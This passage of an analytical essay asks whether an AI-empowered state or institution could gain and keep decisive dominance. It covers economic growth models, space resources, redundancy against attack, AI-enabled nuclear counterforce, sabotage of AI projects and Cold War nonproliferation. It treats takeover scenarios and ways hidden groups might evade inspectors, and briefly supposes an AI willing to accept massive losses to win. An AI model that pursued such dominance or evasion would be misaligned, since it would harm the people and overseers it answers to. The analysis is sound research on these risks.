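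*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives a reason to think that copying would come too late. It considers progress like that of the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Leaks and spying would speed up much less, because they would still depend on people and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. At 100 times the normal pace, a four-year delay would equal 400 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo argues that a lead equal to 30 years of ordinary progress would probably be decisive, since at several points in the last three centuries the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier.

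A leader can stay ahead of each rival even if the rivals together make more discoveries. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that others have made public. Suppose that a leader makes 12 discoveries a year and publishes none, while nine rivals each make 10 and publish half. The leader gains access to 57 new discoveries a year, and each rival to 50. If the rivals pooled everything and shut the leader out, they would win easily, with 90 discoveries a year to the leader's 12. Kokotajlo doubts they would manage this, because AI research depends on rare, talented people talking face to face, which makes sharing it harder than ordinary trade.

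Kokotajlo has little historical evidence to support him. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He answers that an AI project has far fewer leaks than a national economy. That may be true of the software, but the leader would eventually have to use its inventions, and other people could then see, buy or steal them.

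His argument also assumes that the people doing the copying work at human speed. If they had AI nearly as good as the leader's, they could analyse a captured robot almost as fast as the leader had designed it, and they would have the robot to learn from. The argument therefore depends on rivals lacking comparable AI. Finnveden and colleagues' proposed ban on AI better than the institution's own would not be enough, since AI that was only as good would let a rival keep up. Even after years of isolation, a rival could quickly gain such AI by stealing its weights.

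A world government would face another difficulty that Davidson's countries do not. The United States can try to keep a machine from leaving its borders, but a world government's potential rebels would live among its factories and use its products, so it would have to control access building by building. It could, however, forbid them to use what they had learned, which no country can do to a foreign competitor.

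### A rival that starts small

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. He supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as robots and factories, and has nine months before others match its AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end, compared with about $400 trillion for the rest of the world. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later added that the company's chances look better if the nine months start after a burst of rapid progress in AI software.

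The same arithmetic applies to a hidden group. If it began with a millionth of the institution's industrial capital, it would need 20 doublings to catch up with an institution that had stopped growing. At one doubling a year, that would take 20 years, which would give inspectors plenty of time. At one a month, it would take 20 months, and the group would grow from an eighth of the institution's size to parity in the last three, leaving inspectors almost no time to respond to most of the build-up.

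If the institution's capital doubled just as quickly, the group would never catch up. This is the strongest economic argument against the stagnation that Finnveden and colleagues consider compatible with lasting control. In practice, shortages of land, energy and raw materials would slow a hidden group well before it reached parity, because it could not steal enough electricity to run an industry an eighth as large as the world's. The group may not need parity to mount a defensive challenge, though, if defending territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it.

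### A model that includes catching up

Davidson discusses copying but leaves it out of the equation. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, includes it in a mathematical model of a leading and a following bloc. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, AI use across the economy and computing hardware. Imitation tends to shrink these gaps. But better AI encourages wider use, which yields experience that improves the AI.

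When hardware is plentiful and AI does not directly speed up its own improvement, Sytsma finds that the lead grows if

*βρ* > *λₓλ_z*

The left side is the product of the strengths of the two feedbacks, from use to quality (*β*) and from quality to use (*ρ*). The right side is the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality (*λₓ*) and use (*λ_z*) would change without feedback, both negative when the gaps are shrinking. For example, suppose each gap would shrink at 20% a year without feedback, so that the right side is 0.04. With feedbacks of 0.1 each, the left side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. With feedbacks of 0.3 each, the left side is 0.09 and the lead widens despite the copying.

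Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years. The blocs converged in about 20% of runs. The leader became at least 100 times richer in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on how often the blocs converged.

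These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose. In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, better AI directly accelerated the leader's AI progress. Sytsma drew the number that controls this effect evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight had the acceleration built in. A narrower range would have produced far fewer runaway leads. But 82 runs reached a hundredfold gap without this acceleration, nearly all because the leader reinvested its income in more computing hardware. A leader could therefore pull far ahead even if better AI never directly accelerates its AI progress.

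He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package, which restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research, prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the runs with self-accelerating AI. A shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that the package succeeded in more than 90% of the runs without such AI, and that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-accelerating AI and 14.5 years without. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late, which fits the view that an institution is most vulnerable in its first decades.

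Sytsma's blocs are whole economies that compete openly. He assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and stays under its owners' control, and he leaves out alliances and trade in goods. Most importantly, his model measures income, and neither he nor Davidson models fighting. A state with a small nuclear arsenal may be able to resist a far larger economy.

### Making a lead permanent in space

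Even a runaway lead might be temporary. Davidson expects growth to stop when technology reaches its limits, and the countries behind would then catch up. To stay ahead, the leader would have to own more of something nobody can copy. Davidson suggests the resources of space, especially sunlight, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If raw materials allowed, a country that captured the rest could raise its output about a billionfold.

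In the more modest version of this argument, each country takes space resources in proportion to its economy. A country with 90% of world output would get 90% of the solar system and keep that share even after everyone had the same technology. In the more ambitious version, a country with 60% of world output takes nearly everything, because whoever arrives first can keep the others out. Davidson finds this plausible but does not try to settle it. Other countries would anticipate this outcome, and they might fight or demand guarantees while they were still strong enough to do so.

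Access to orbit is already quite concentrated. In a podcast episode announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether the United States could use this to lock its rivals out of space. The advantages of going first include scarce orbital positions, more chances to learn from failure and the ability to build without launching materials from Earth. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but not use them.

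A space economy big enough to matter is still some way off. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* finds that even data centres in orbit depend on launch costs falling towards $100 per kilogram. One commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets do not favour permanent control by one actor. Another guesses that Earth has so much room for growth that one actor might gain a decisive lead before anyone industrialised space. In that case, space would matter mainly for keeping the lead. A dominant institution could protect its lead for a long time by controlling launches, which are hard to hide because they are bright and hot.

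### How many copies are enough?

A large lead would not protect the institution from a rival that wanted only to destroy it. For that it relies on redundancy, which can be very effective if each site's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose the institution keeps everything it needs to recover at each of 1,000 sites, and an enemy's attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the sites' fates are independent, the chance of losing them all is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With 2,000 sites it falls to about two in a billion.

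Independence does nearly all the work in that calculation. Now add a 1% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw that disables every copy at once, such as a faulty update that reaches every site. If *c* is the chance of the common cause, *p* the chance that an attack destroys any one site and *n* the number of sites, the chance of losing everything is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

This comes to about 1% whether there are 1,000 sites, 2,000 or a million, because the first term was always the larger danger and adding copies shrinks only the second.

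The engineer Paul Baran identified this condition while designing communications for the US Air Force during the Cold War. He asked how a network could survive the simultaneous destruction of many distant stations, which makes his work a useful test of what redundancy can do. In *On Distributed Communications Networks*, Baran (1962) advises planners to choose a form of redundancy in which damage to each added element is roughly independent of damage to the others. If the damage is fully independent, reliability improves exponentially with the number of elements.

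### Baran's simulated attacks

In a centralised network every station connects through one hub, so an enemy can disable the network by destroying the hub. Baran's *On Distributed Communications* (1964) proposed a grid in which each station connects to its neighbours and can pass messages along any surviving route. Baran measured redundancy by the number of links. A network with redundancy level one has the fewest links that can join all its stations, and a level-two network has twice as many.

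Baran simulated attacks on an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations, varying each station's chance of being destroyed from 0 to 100 percent. He then counted the surviving stations that could still communicate with the largest surviving group. He excluded survivors cut off from that group because they could not act together with it.

A redundancy level of about three was enough to withstand very heavy attacks, and further links added little. If half the stations were destroyed, no design could keep more than about half in contact, and these networks came close to that limit. But once damage passed a certain level, a network that had held together rapidly broke into isolated groups of stations.

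Losing links mattered less than losing stations. With every station intact, the network lost little even when its links were out of service about half the time. But this required flexible routing. When Baran gave each pair of stations three fixed, separate routes instead of letting messages take any open path, even slight unreliability caused a marked loss of communication. His series also included simulations suggesting that stations could route messages efficiently using only local information, so an institution built this way would need no headquarters that an enemy could attack.

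By Baran's figures, an attacker would have to destroy 32 links to cut one network in two. With weapons that each had a 50% chance of destroying their target, the attacker would need 288 of them, or nine for each link, for a better than 90% chance of success. Even then, nearly half the original stations could remain in contact. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 1,000 of the institution's sites with the same weapons, an attacker would need about 14 for each site, or 14,000 altogether.

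Redundancy helps the institution detect rivals as well as survive an attack. The more sites it has, the larger and more visible a programme a rival needs to attack them by conventional means, and an arsenal of 14,000 weapons would be difficult to build in secret. This doesn't apply to a rival looking for a flaw that all the sites share. The same computer code could disable ten sites or ten thousand, and the programme that produced it might consist of a few people and their machines.

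Baran's simulations do not cover an attack by an enemy who has found a fault in the switching equipment that all the stations share. He assumed that the stations were far enough apart that one weapon would seldom destroy two, and he treated each station's chance of destruction separately. His simulations are good evidence that distance and alternative routes protect against local damage, but they do not show how often a shared fault would bring down the whole system.

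### What diversity can add

Copies protect against a common cause of failure only if they differ in the relevant way. Suppose the institution divides its 1,000 sites between two independently designed systems, and each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both designs fail is one in 10,000. Even when the sites also face the same attack, which has a 99% chance of destroying each site independently, the risk of losing every site falls from about 1% with one design to about 0.03% with two.

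Two designs are difficult to make truly independent, because they may use the same chips, draw on the same power grid or rely on the same mistaken theory of how an enemy would attack. With two designs, the chance that at least one fails also rises to about 2%, so the institution would accept a greater risk of losing half its sites in return for a much smaller risk of losing them all.

Loyal AI makes this choice harder. The stored original in MacAskill's account guards against gradual changes in the working systems, but if it has a hidden flaw, every copy and every check shares it. Several differently trained systems would be less likely to fail together, but each would need its own proof of loyalty, and a single disloyal one with control of weapons might start a war. Finnveden and colleagues' compromise is to take majority votes among systems with slightly different histories, but those systems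 may still share a flaw from their original training.

### Surviving an attack and still ruling afterwards

The survival calculation gives only the probability that at least one site remains. In the original example, where each of 1,000 sites has a 99% chance of destruction, the institution will almost certainly keep at least one site, but it will keep only ten on average. The chance that 20 or more remain is about one in 300. An institution that needed 2% of its sites to govern the world would therefore almost certainly lose control after such an attack, even if it survived.

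Dominance depends on how much the leader has relative to its rivals. In year 30 of the growth example, the larger economy produces 600 units and the smaller 100. If an attack destroyed nine tenths of the larger economy and left the smaller untouched, their outputs would be 60 and 100. The former follower would then have more than half of the total and would be growing at 5% a year against 3%, so the acceleration that had protected the leader would now benefit its rival.

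Fast growth could also help the institution recover. If ten of its 1,000 sites survived, it would need between six and seven doublings to rebuild, which would take almost seven years if capital doubled annually and less than seven months if it doubled monthly. Baran counted the stations still in contact after a single raid, but the institution would have to rebuild while people who had already hurt it prepared another attack, and they might strike before it finished.

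## Whether weaker powers could hold out by threatening mass destruction

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot make Russia give up anything its government considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, use this example in an interview with 80,000 Hours to show how nuclear weapons limit the power of wealth. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. North Korea also has China as a neighbour, so its weapons may not be the whole explanation. Even so, the leader in the growth example was only about 50 times richer than its rival in year 33, when the contest looked settled.

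The poorer state is protected by a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after absorbing a first attack. Even an attacker with many more weapons cannot defeat such a state without suffering more damage than it would accept. Winter-Levy follows the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis in arguing that disputes between nuclear states depend less on strength than on which side will run the greater risk of escalation. A government fighting for its survival will usually risk more than one seeking an advantage abroad. Nuclear weapons are therefore much more useful for deterring attack than for forcing other states to obey. A rival that kept a reliable second strike would already have succeeded in a defensive challenge, because the institution would have to leave it alone.

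AI might remove this protection in three ways. An attacker could find and destroy every weapon at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence would probably withstand all three. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike practical by the mid-2030s. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large lead might make such a strike possible, but that the attacker could not be sure enough of success to justify the risk.

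### Finding every submarine

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines, which can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean is full of background noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help detect them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite searches for surface wakes, and by steering underwater drones that follow any submarine they find.

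The attacker would have to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same moment. Suppose a country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each one. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

A single breakthrough in detection could also endanger a whole submarine fleet, because a sensor that exposed one submarine would probably expose others of the same design.

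The United States came close to this during the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and to reach the open Atlantic they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had laid listening devices. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s who was confident of doing "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. Pimpale thinks the United States has probably since lost this ability against both Russia and China.

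Defenders can protect their submarines without matching the attacker's technology. They can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam sensors, or keep their fleet near home, where surface ships can drive off pursuers. The sensors also have physical limits. Doubling the distance to a submarine cuts its magnetic signal to an eighth. Satellite lasers cannot penetrate cloud, and neither lasers nor radar can detect submarines under sea ice. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

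Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right if both sides improve together, but expects AI to help one side much more than the other. A leader might build the necessary surveillance system in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven, even if AI did most of the design. Until then, the defender would have to rely on improvised measures such as decoys and changed patrols.

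### Finding every launcher

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which move between hiding places at night or under cloud. A truck is much easier to see than a submarine. Pimpale thinks a state could already build a network of radar satellites that follows trucks across a whole country, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028. AI would help pick the launchers out of an enormous number of images. An attacker that knew where the launchers were would have fewer places to bomb, which is important if it has a limited number of warheads.

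The launchers' owner has cheap countermeasures. It can cover roads with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras, drive decoy trucks, or attack the satellites in a crisis. Pimpale expects mesh and decoys to take only weeks or months to put in place. But better sensors would push the owner towards sealed tunnels and other costly shelters, until the system resembled the fixed networks that the United States considered and abandoned for its MX missile in the 1980s. The launchers might survive, but they would no longer be a cheap way to deter an attack.

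In peacetime the search is much smaller, because both countries usually keep their launchers in known garrisons and only a few submarines at sea. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack the most technically feasible kind. It would work only if the target had not noticed the preparations, since a worried government would disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea.

### Blocking the order and stopping the missiles

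An attack on command systems alone would be unlikely to prevent retaliation. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Submarine crews may not need a new order. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

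Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack the most plausible way to disrupt command systems, and also the hardest to assess. The attacker could not test its code on the real network without risking discovery, and the target might mistake the intrusion for the start of a war. Pimpale and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* both treat an attack on command systems mainly as a way to gain time, perhaps minutes or hours, to hunt for the remaining weapons.

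Missile defence would have to stop whatever the first strike missed. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for national defence, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each of 11 warheads, and each interceptor's chance of hitting was independent of the others, it would have a 96% chance of stopping any particular warhead but a 37% chance of letting at least one through. An enemy could make this harder by adding decoys, which cost much less than interceptors.

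Pimpale's case for change rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the leader's costs by a factor of ten, mostly by automating design, testing and paperwork, while its rival's costs stay the same.

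The figures in the essay leave some doubt about this. A tenfold saving would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Pimpale's example of a reversed ratio, with interceptors at $100,000, would need a hundredfold saving. The evidence on costs comes partly from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and 21% to 22% on administration. If AI eliminated both, 31% to 51% of the original cost would remain, so costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale expects savings there too, because an instrument that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

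Cost estimates for a full defence system differ by more than a factor of 100. Winter-Levy mentions American discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors, because the defender does not know where the launch will come from and has to spread them around the planet. At that rate, Pimpale's 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one place, and far fewer of the faster-climbing missiles that a great power might have. This might be enough against the remnants of an arsenal, but Pimpale agrees that it would not stop an intact one.

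The plan therefore needs both surprise and a large missile defence, which are hard to combine. Winter-Levy notes that a state could keep a sudden improvement in its computer analysis of intelligence data secret. It could not hide the construction of 100,000 interceptors over the three to five years that Pimpale allows for building an effective defence. A rival that saw this construction would disperse its launchers and build more warheads. Pimpale recognises this problem and relies on the leader to answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can devise the next.

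### Whether a leader would take the risk

Even if the technology worked, a leader would have to trust it enough to act on it. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would then have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on a claim that nobody could fully test beforehand. Governments have also not always used the advantages they had. For example, the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did, but it did not launch a preventive attack.

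Strategists disagree about how much of a rival's arsenal a first strike would have to destroy to be worthwhile. Winter-Levy reports that most academic theorists see little value in destroying 90% of Russia's weapons, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Leaders who think this way might attack without being certain of destroying every weapon. More accurate weapons could also make leaders less reluctant to attack. Pimpale thinks they would allow smaller warheads and reduce civilian deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands.

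The leader may not need to attack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a state that uses its economic and military lead to demand one concession after another, each too small to justify nuclear war. This is also dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict which demand will provoke one. But according to the essay, nuclear weapons would probably mainly give weaker states more time, and how much that helps depends on what they can do with it. China has its own AI industry and could use the time to strengthen its deterrent. Russia has a larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and forces would gradually become obsolete. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to subdue.

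All these judgements rest on public information, and Pimpale describes the longer essay as qualitative because much of the data for a numerical analysis is secret. Analysts can use public information to identify physical limits and calculate what an attacker would have to achieve, but they cannot establish how well a navy tracks its rivals today or whether someone has already broken into a command network. They therefore cannot give a credible probability of success. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green concluding that the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than is commonly acknowledged. An outside analyst in the 1970s might well have judged those submarines safer than they were.

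This evidence mainly concerns whether an institution could become dominant while other states still had nuclear weapons. Once the institution was dominant, a rival would have to rebuild a nuclear force inside territory the institution governed, with no navy to protect its submarines and no border to keep inspectors out.

### Destroying an institution and coercing it

Nuclear deterrence works against governments that fear losing their cities. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* objected that an AI might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side, since the survivors could restore lost systems from backups and rebuild. The author replied that such an AI would need only a small lead before it was willing to fight. A state that values its citizens would need to be strong enough to win with almost no losses.

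A rival may be able to coerce an institution that it could not destroy, because it only has to threaten something the institution values. An engineered pandemic, for example, could kill most of humanity and leave a fully automated institution running its factories and armies as before. But if the institution existed to protect those people, the threat of a pandemic might force it to bargain. An institution that still relied on human engineers would be vulnerable to both the threat and the pandemic itself.

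This gives rulers an incentive to care less about their subjects, because an indifferent tyranny would be harder to blackmail than a democracy with the same weapons. The essay warns that leaders may find it easier to gamble with civilians' safety once they no longer need them for work or defence. A more humane institution could make itself harder to blackmail by protecting its people with shelters, vaccines and stores of food. The rival's aims also matter, because rebels who wanted to free the population would find it awkward to threaten to kill it.

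The rival's chances also depend on what it demands. If it told the institution to disband, giving in would end the institution's rule, so the institution might prefer to endure the attack. A demand to leave one region alone would be much easier to accept. But an institution that expected to rule for thousands of years would also have to consider whether conceding would encourage later blackmailers. It might instruct its AI never to make concessions under threat and publicise the instruction. A rival that believed the AI would follow this instruction would have nothing to gain from making a threat, though a rival that doubted it might make one as a test.

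### Doomsday devices

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme form of this threat, a doomsday machine that would automatically kill everyone on Earth if an enemy attacked its owner. Kahn used the machine to test ideas about deterrence. He did not recommend building one, because a fault or miscalculation could end human life with nobody able to intervene.

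Pimpale considers a more limited device for a state whose missiles can no longer get through. The state would explode bombs designed for heavy fallout on its own soil, and the wind would carry the radiation to its enemy. Missile defences would be useless against this, but a surprise attack might destroy the bombs before they went off. Most of the fallout would also come down close to the explosion, so the state would do far more harm to itself than to a distant enemy. Pimpale suggests that tens of thousands to millions of people might die in the enemy country, depending on the number of bombs and how well people had prepared.

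Kahn's proposals for those preparations included grading food by how contaminated it was and reserving the cleanest for children and pregnant women. Shops would sell one of the more contaminated grades only to people aged 45 and over, who would probably die of something else before the radiation gave them cancer. Measures like these would weaken the threat by helping more people survive the attack.

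The greater difficulty is making the threat credible. Once an enemy had attacked, setting off the bombs would kill many of the country's own survivors and bring it no benefit, so the enemy might reasonably suspect a bluff. An automatic trigger like the one in Kahn's machine would make the threat more believable, because no one would have to decide to carry it out, but a faulty sensor could then set off the bombs.

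A threat also deters only people who know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when an American general orders an attack, so the machine deters nobody. But announcing such a device gives the enemy time to store food, build shelters or plan a strike against it, which is why Pimpale calls doomsday weapons a wasting asset, meaning one that loses value over time. Other countries would also have good reason to impose sanctions on the builder, since they would share the danger and gain nothing.

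A hidden group living under a dominant institution would find it especially hard to make a threat and stay hidden. The group would have to build the weapon in complete secrecy. To gain anything from it, the group would then have to prove that the weapon existed and worked without revealing where it was. A sample or small demonstration might convince the institution, but it would also give inspectors physical evidence to trace. The group would then have to keep the weapon hidden from a vast number of AI investigators who knew what they were looking for.

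This protects the institution only against rivals who want concessions. A group that wanted to kill people or destroy the institution would not have to announce anything, so inspectors would have to find its weapon without warning.

### Attacking before dominance is complete

A state that doubts its deterrent will survive has a reason to act early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one state a "strategic monopoly", meaning power great enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A rival might begin by spying and covertly interfering with a model's training. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missile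 strikes, and finally a wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are fairly easy to damage. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in.

Pimpale is less confident that sabotage would achieve much. Several kinds of cyberattack together might delay the leader by months, but the leader might need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival. The delay would help only if the weaker state used it to catch up or to strengthen its arsenal. A late missile strike on data centres might accomplish even less, because it would hinder the training of new models but the leader could still run its existing ones with fairly little computing power.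 Weaker powers would therefore gain most by attacking early, when they would be least certain that an attack was necessary.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for the United States racing to build superintelligence also implies that rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a significant risk of war: the rivals do not realise what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they have a good chance of winning the race. If rivals did not realise what was at stake, there would be no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely because energy use, construction and the movements of researchers would reveal the project. Rivals would think they had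 a good chance of winning only if the race were very close, which would leave no time to spare for safety.

They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

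10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is greater than one in nine. Even weak trust would be enough. But if racing alone were worth 9, each side would need to think restraint by the other more likely than not. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate the world would value winning alone much more highly, and might race even if it was certain that everyone else would stop.

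A leader without such ambitions could try to reassure its rivals. The preventive war that *Demonstrating Restraint* warns of could start even if dominance were technically impossible, since rivals need only fear it. Promises are hard to believe because penalties that seem severe today could look trivial to a state with overwhelming power, and because that state's leaders or their aims may change. Spending money to show good intentions would not help much either, since an aggressive state would have even more reason to pay if avoiding war now let it conquer its rivals later. One of the more promising ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

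*Demonstrating Restraint* notes that researchers differ widely on how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Rivals would probably be unsure whether dominance was possible or what the leader would do with it, so modest reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking. But uncertainty can also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy warns that worried governments might drive their missile trucks faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Both steps make a deterrent harder to destroy but increase the risk of launching it by mistake.

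Negotiation may be the weaker side's best option, but the terms could be harsh. Pimpale expects a leader to bargain based on its future strength, because it could get more by waiting. The most important concession might be giving up claims in space, which would seem abstract and painless at the time. If Davidson is right that the resources of space could make an economic lead permanent, a nuclear-armed state might keep its territory and missiles but sign away its chance of ever catching up.

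## Attempts by stronger states to stop nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of strong states trying to keep weaker ones from arming. They are among the hardest weapons to build in secret, because a bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium. In natural uranium, only about seven atoms in 1,000 are the isotope U-235, and weapons designers usually want about 900. Enriching uranium to that level has generally taken large plants, special equipment and many staff. An institution that could not find a programme like this would be unlikely to find smaller ones.

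The United States lost its nuclear monopoly after four years. Iraq gave up its nuclear programme only after losing a war. After two bombing campaigns against Iran, nobody outside the country can say exactly where its enriched uranium is.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

At the end of the Second World War the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its economy was about three times as large as the Soviet Union's, and the German invasion had wrecked much of Soviet industry. The United States had a smaller advantage in usable military force. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, all unassembled, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Western Europe if war broke out.

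The United States first tried to prevent a Soviet bomb by agreement. In March 1946 a group led by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines. They doubted that inspectors could police plants run by national governments, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and the difference lies mostly in the owner's intent. If the authority alone could run such plants, any plant run by anyone else would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge motives.

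The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Inspectors would have free access to every country, and violators would face certain punishment, which no state could escape by using its Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed before controls began, and it insisted on keeping the veto.

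If the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors before the United States disarmed, it would reveal its military sites to a country that still had atomic bombs. If the United States disarmed first, it would depend on controls that did not yet exist. A UN commission approved the American plan for international control of atomic energy by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. In August 1945, Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so better terms might not have changed the result.

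Some proposed using or threatening force instead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic facilities of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

President Truman's government never adopted this policy and probably could not have carried it out. In May 1949 a panel of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. A more limited attack on the bomb project would have required knowing where its plants were,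 and the United States had no satellites and very few agents in the Soviet Union. Many officials also considered an unprovoked attack immoral. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected one on both military and moral grounds.

American leaders also thought they had more time. According to *(W)Archives* in War on the Rocks, at the end of the war the intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, Groves expected it to take 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had very little good uranium ore, and the United States and Britain were buying up as much of the world's supply as they could. But Soviet forces had seized uranium in Germany, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia soon supplied more.

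According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton blames the error on organisation. He argues that American intelligence on Nazi Germany's atomic project succeeded because Groves controlled the whole effort, and that nobody had similar control over the effort against the Soviet Union. That may be part of the explanation, but the Americans also had better access in Germany, where their scientists followed the advancing armies, read captured papers and questioned the physicists. Nobody could do that in the Soviet Union.

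The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters, and chemists traced it to a recent atomic explosion. The US Air Force had set up this air-sampling system less than two years earlier. It worked very well, but it could detect a bomb only after it exploded. On 20 September, while scientists were confirming the result, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued a memorandum that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

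### How inspectors define timely detection

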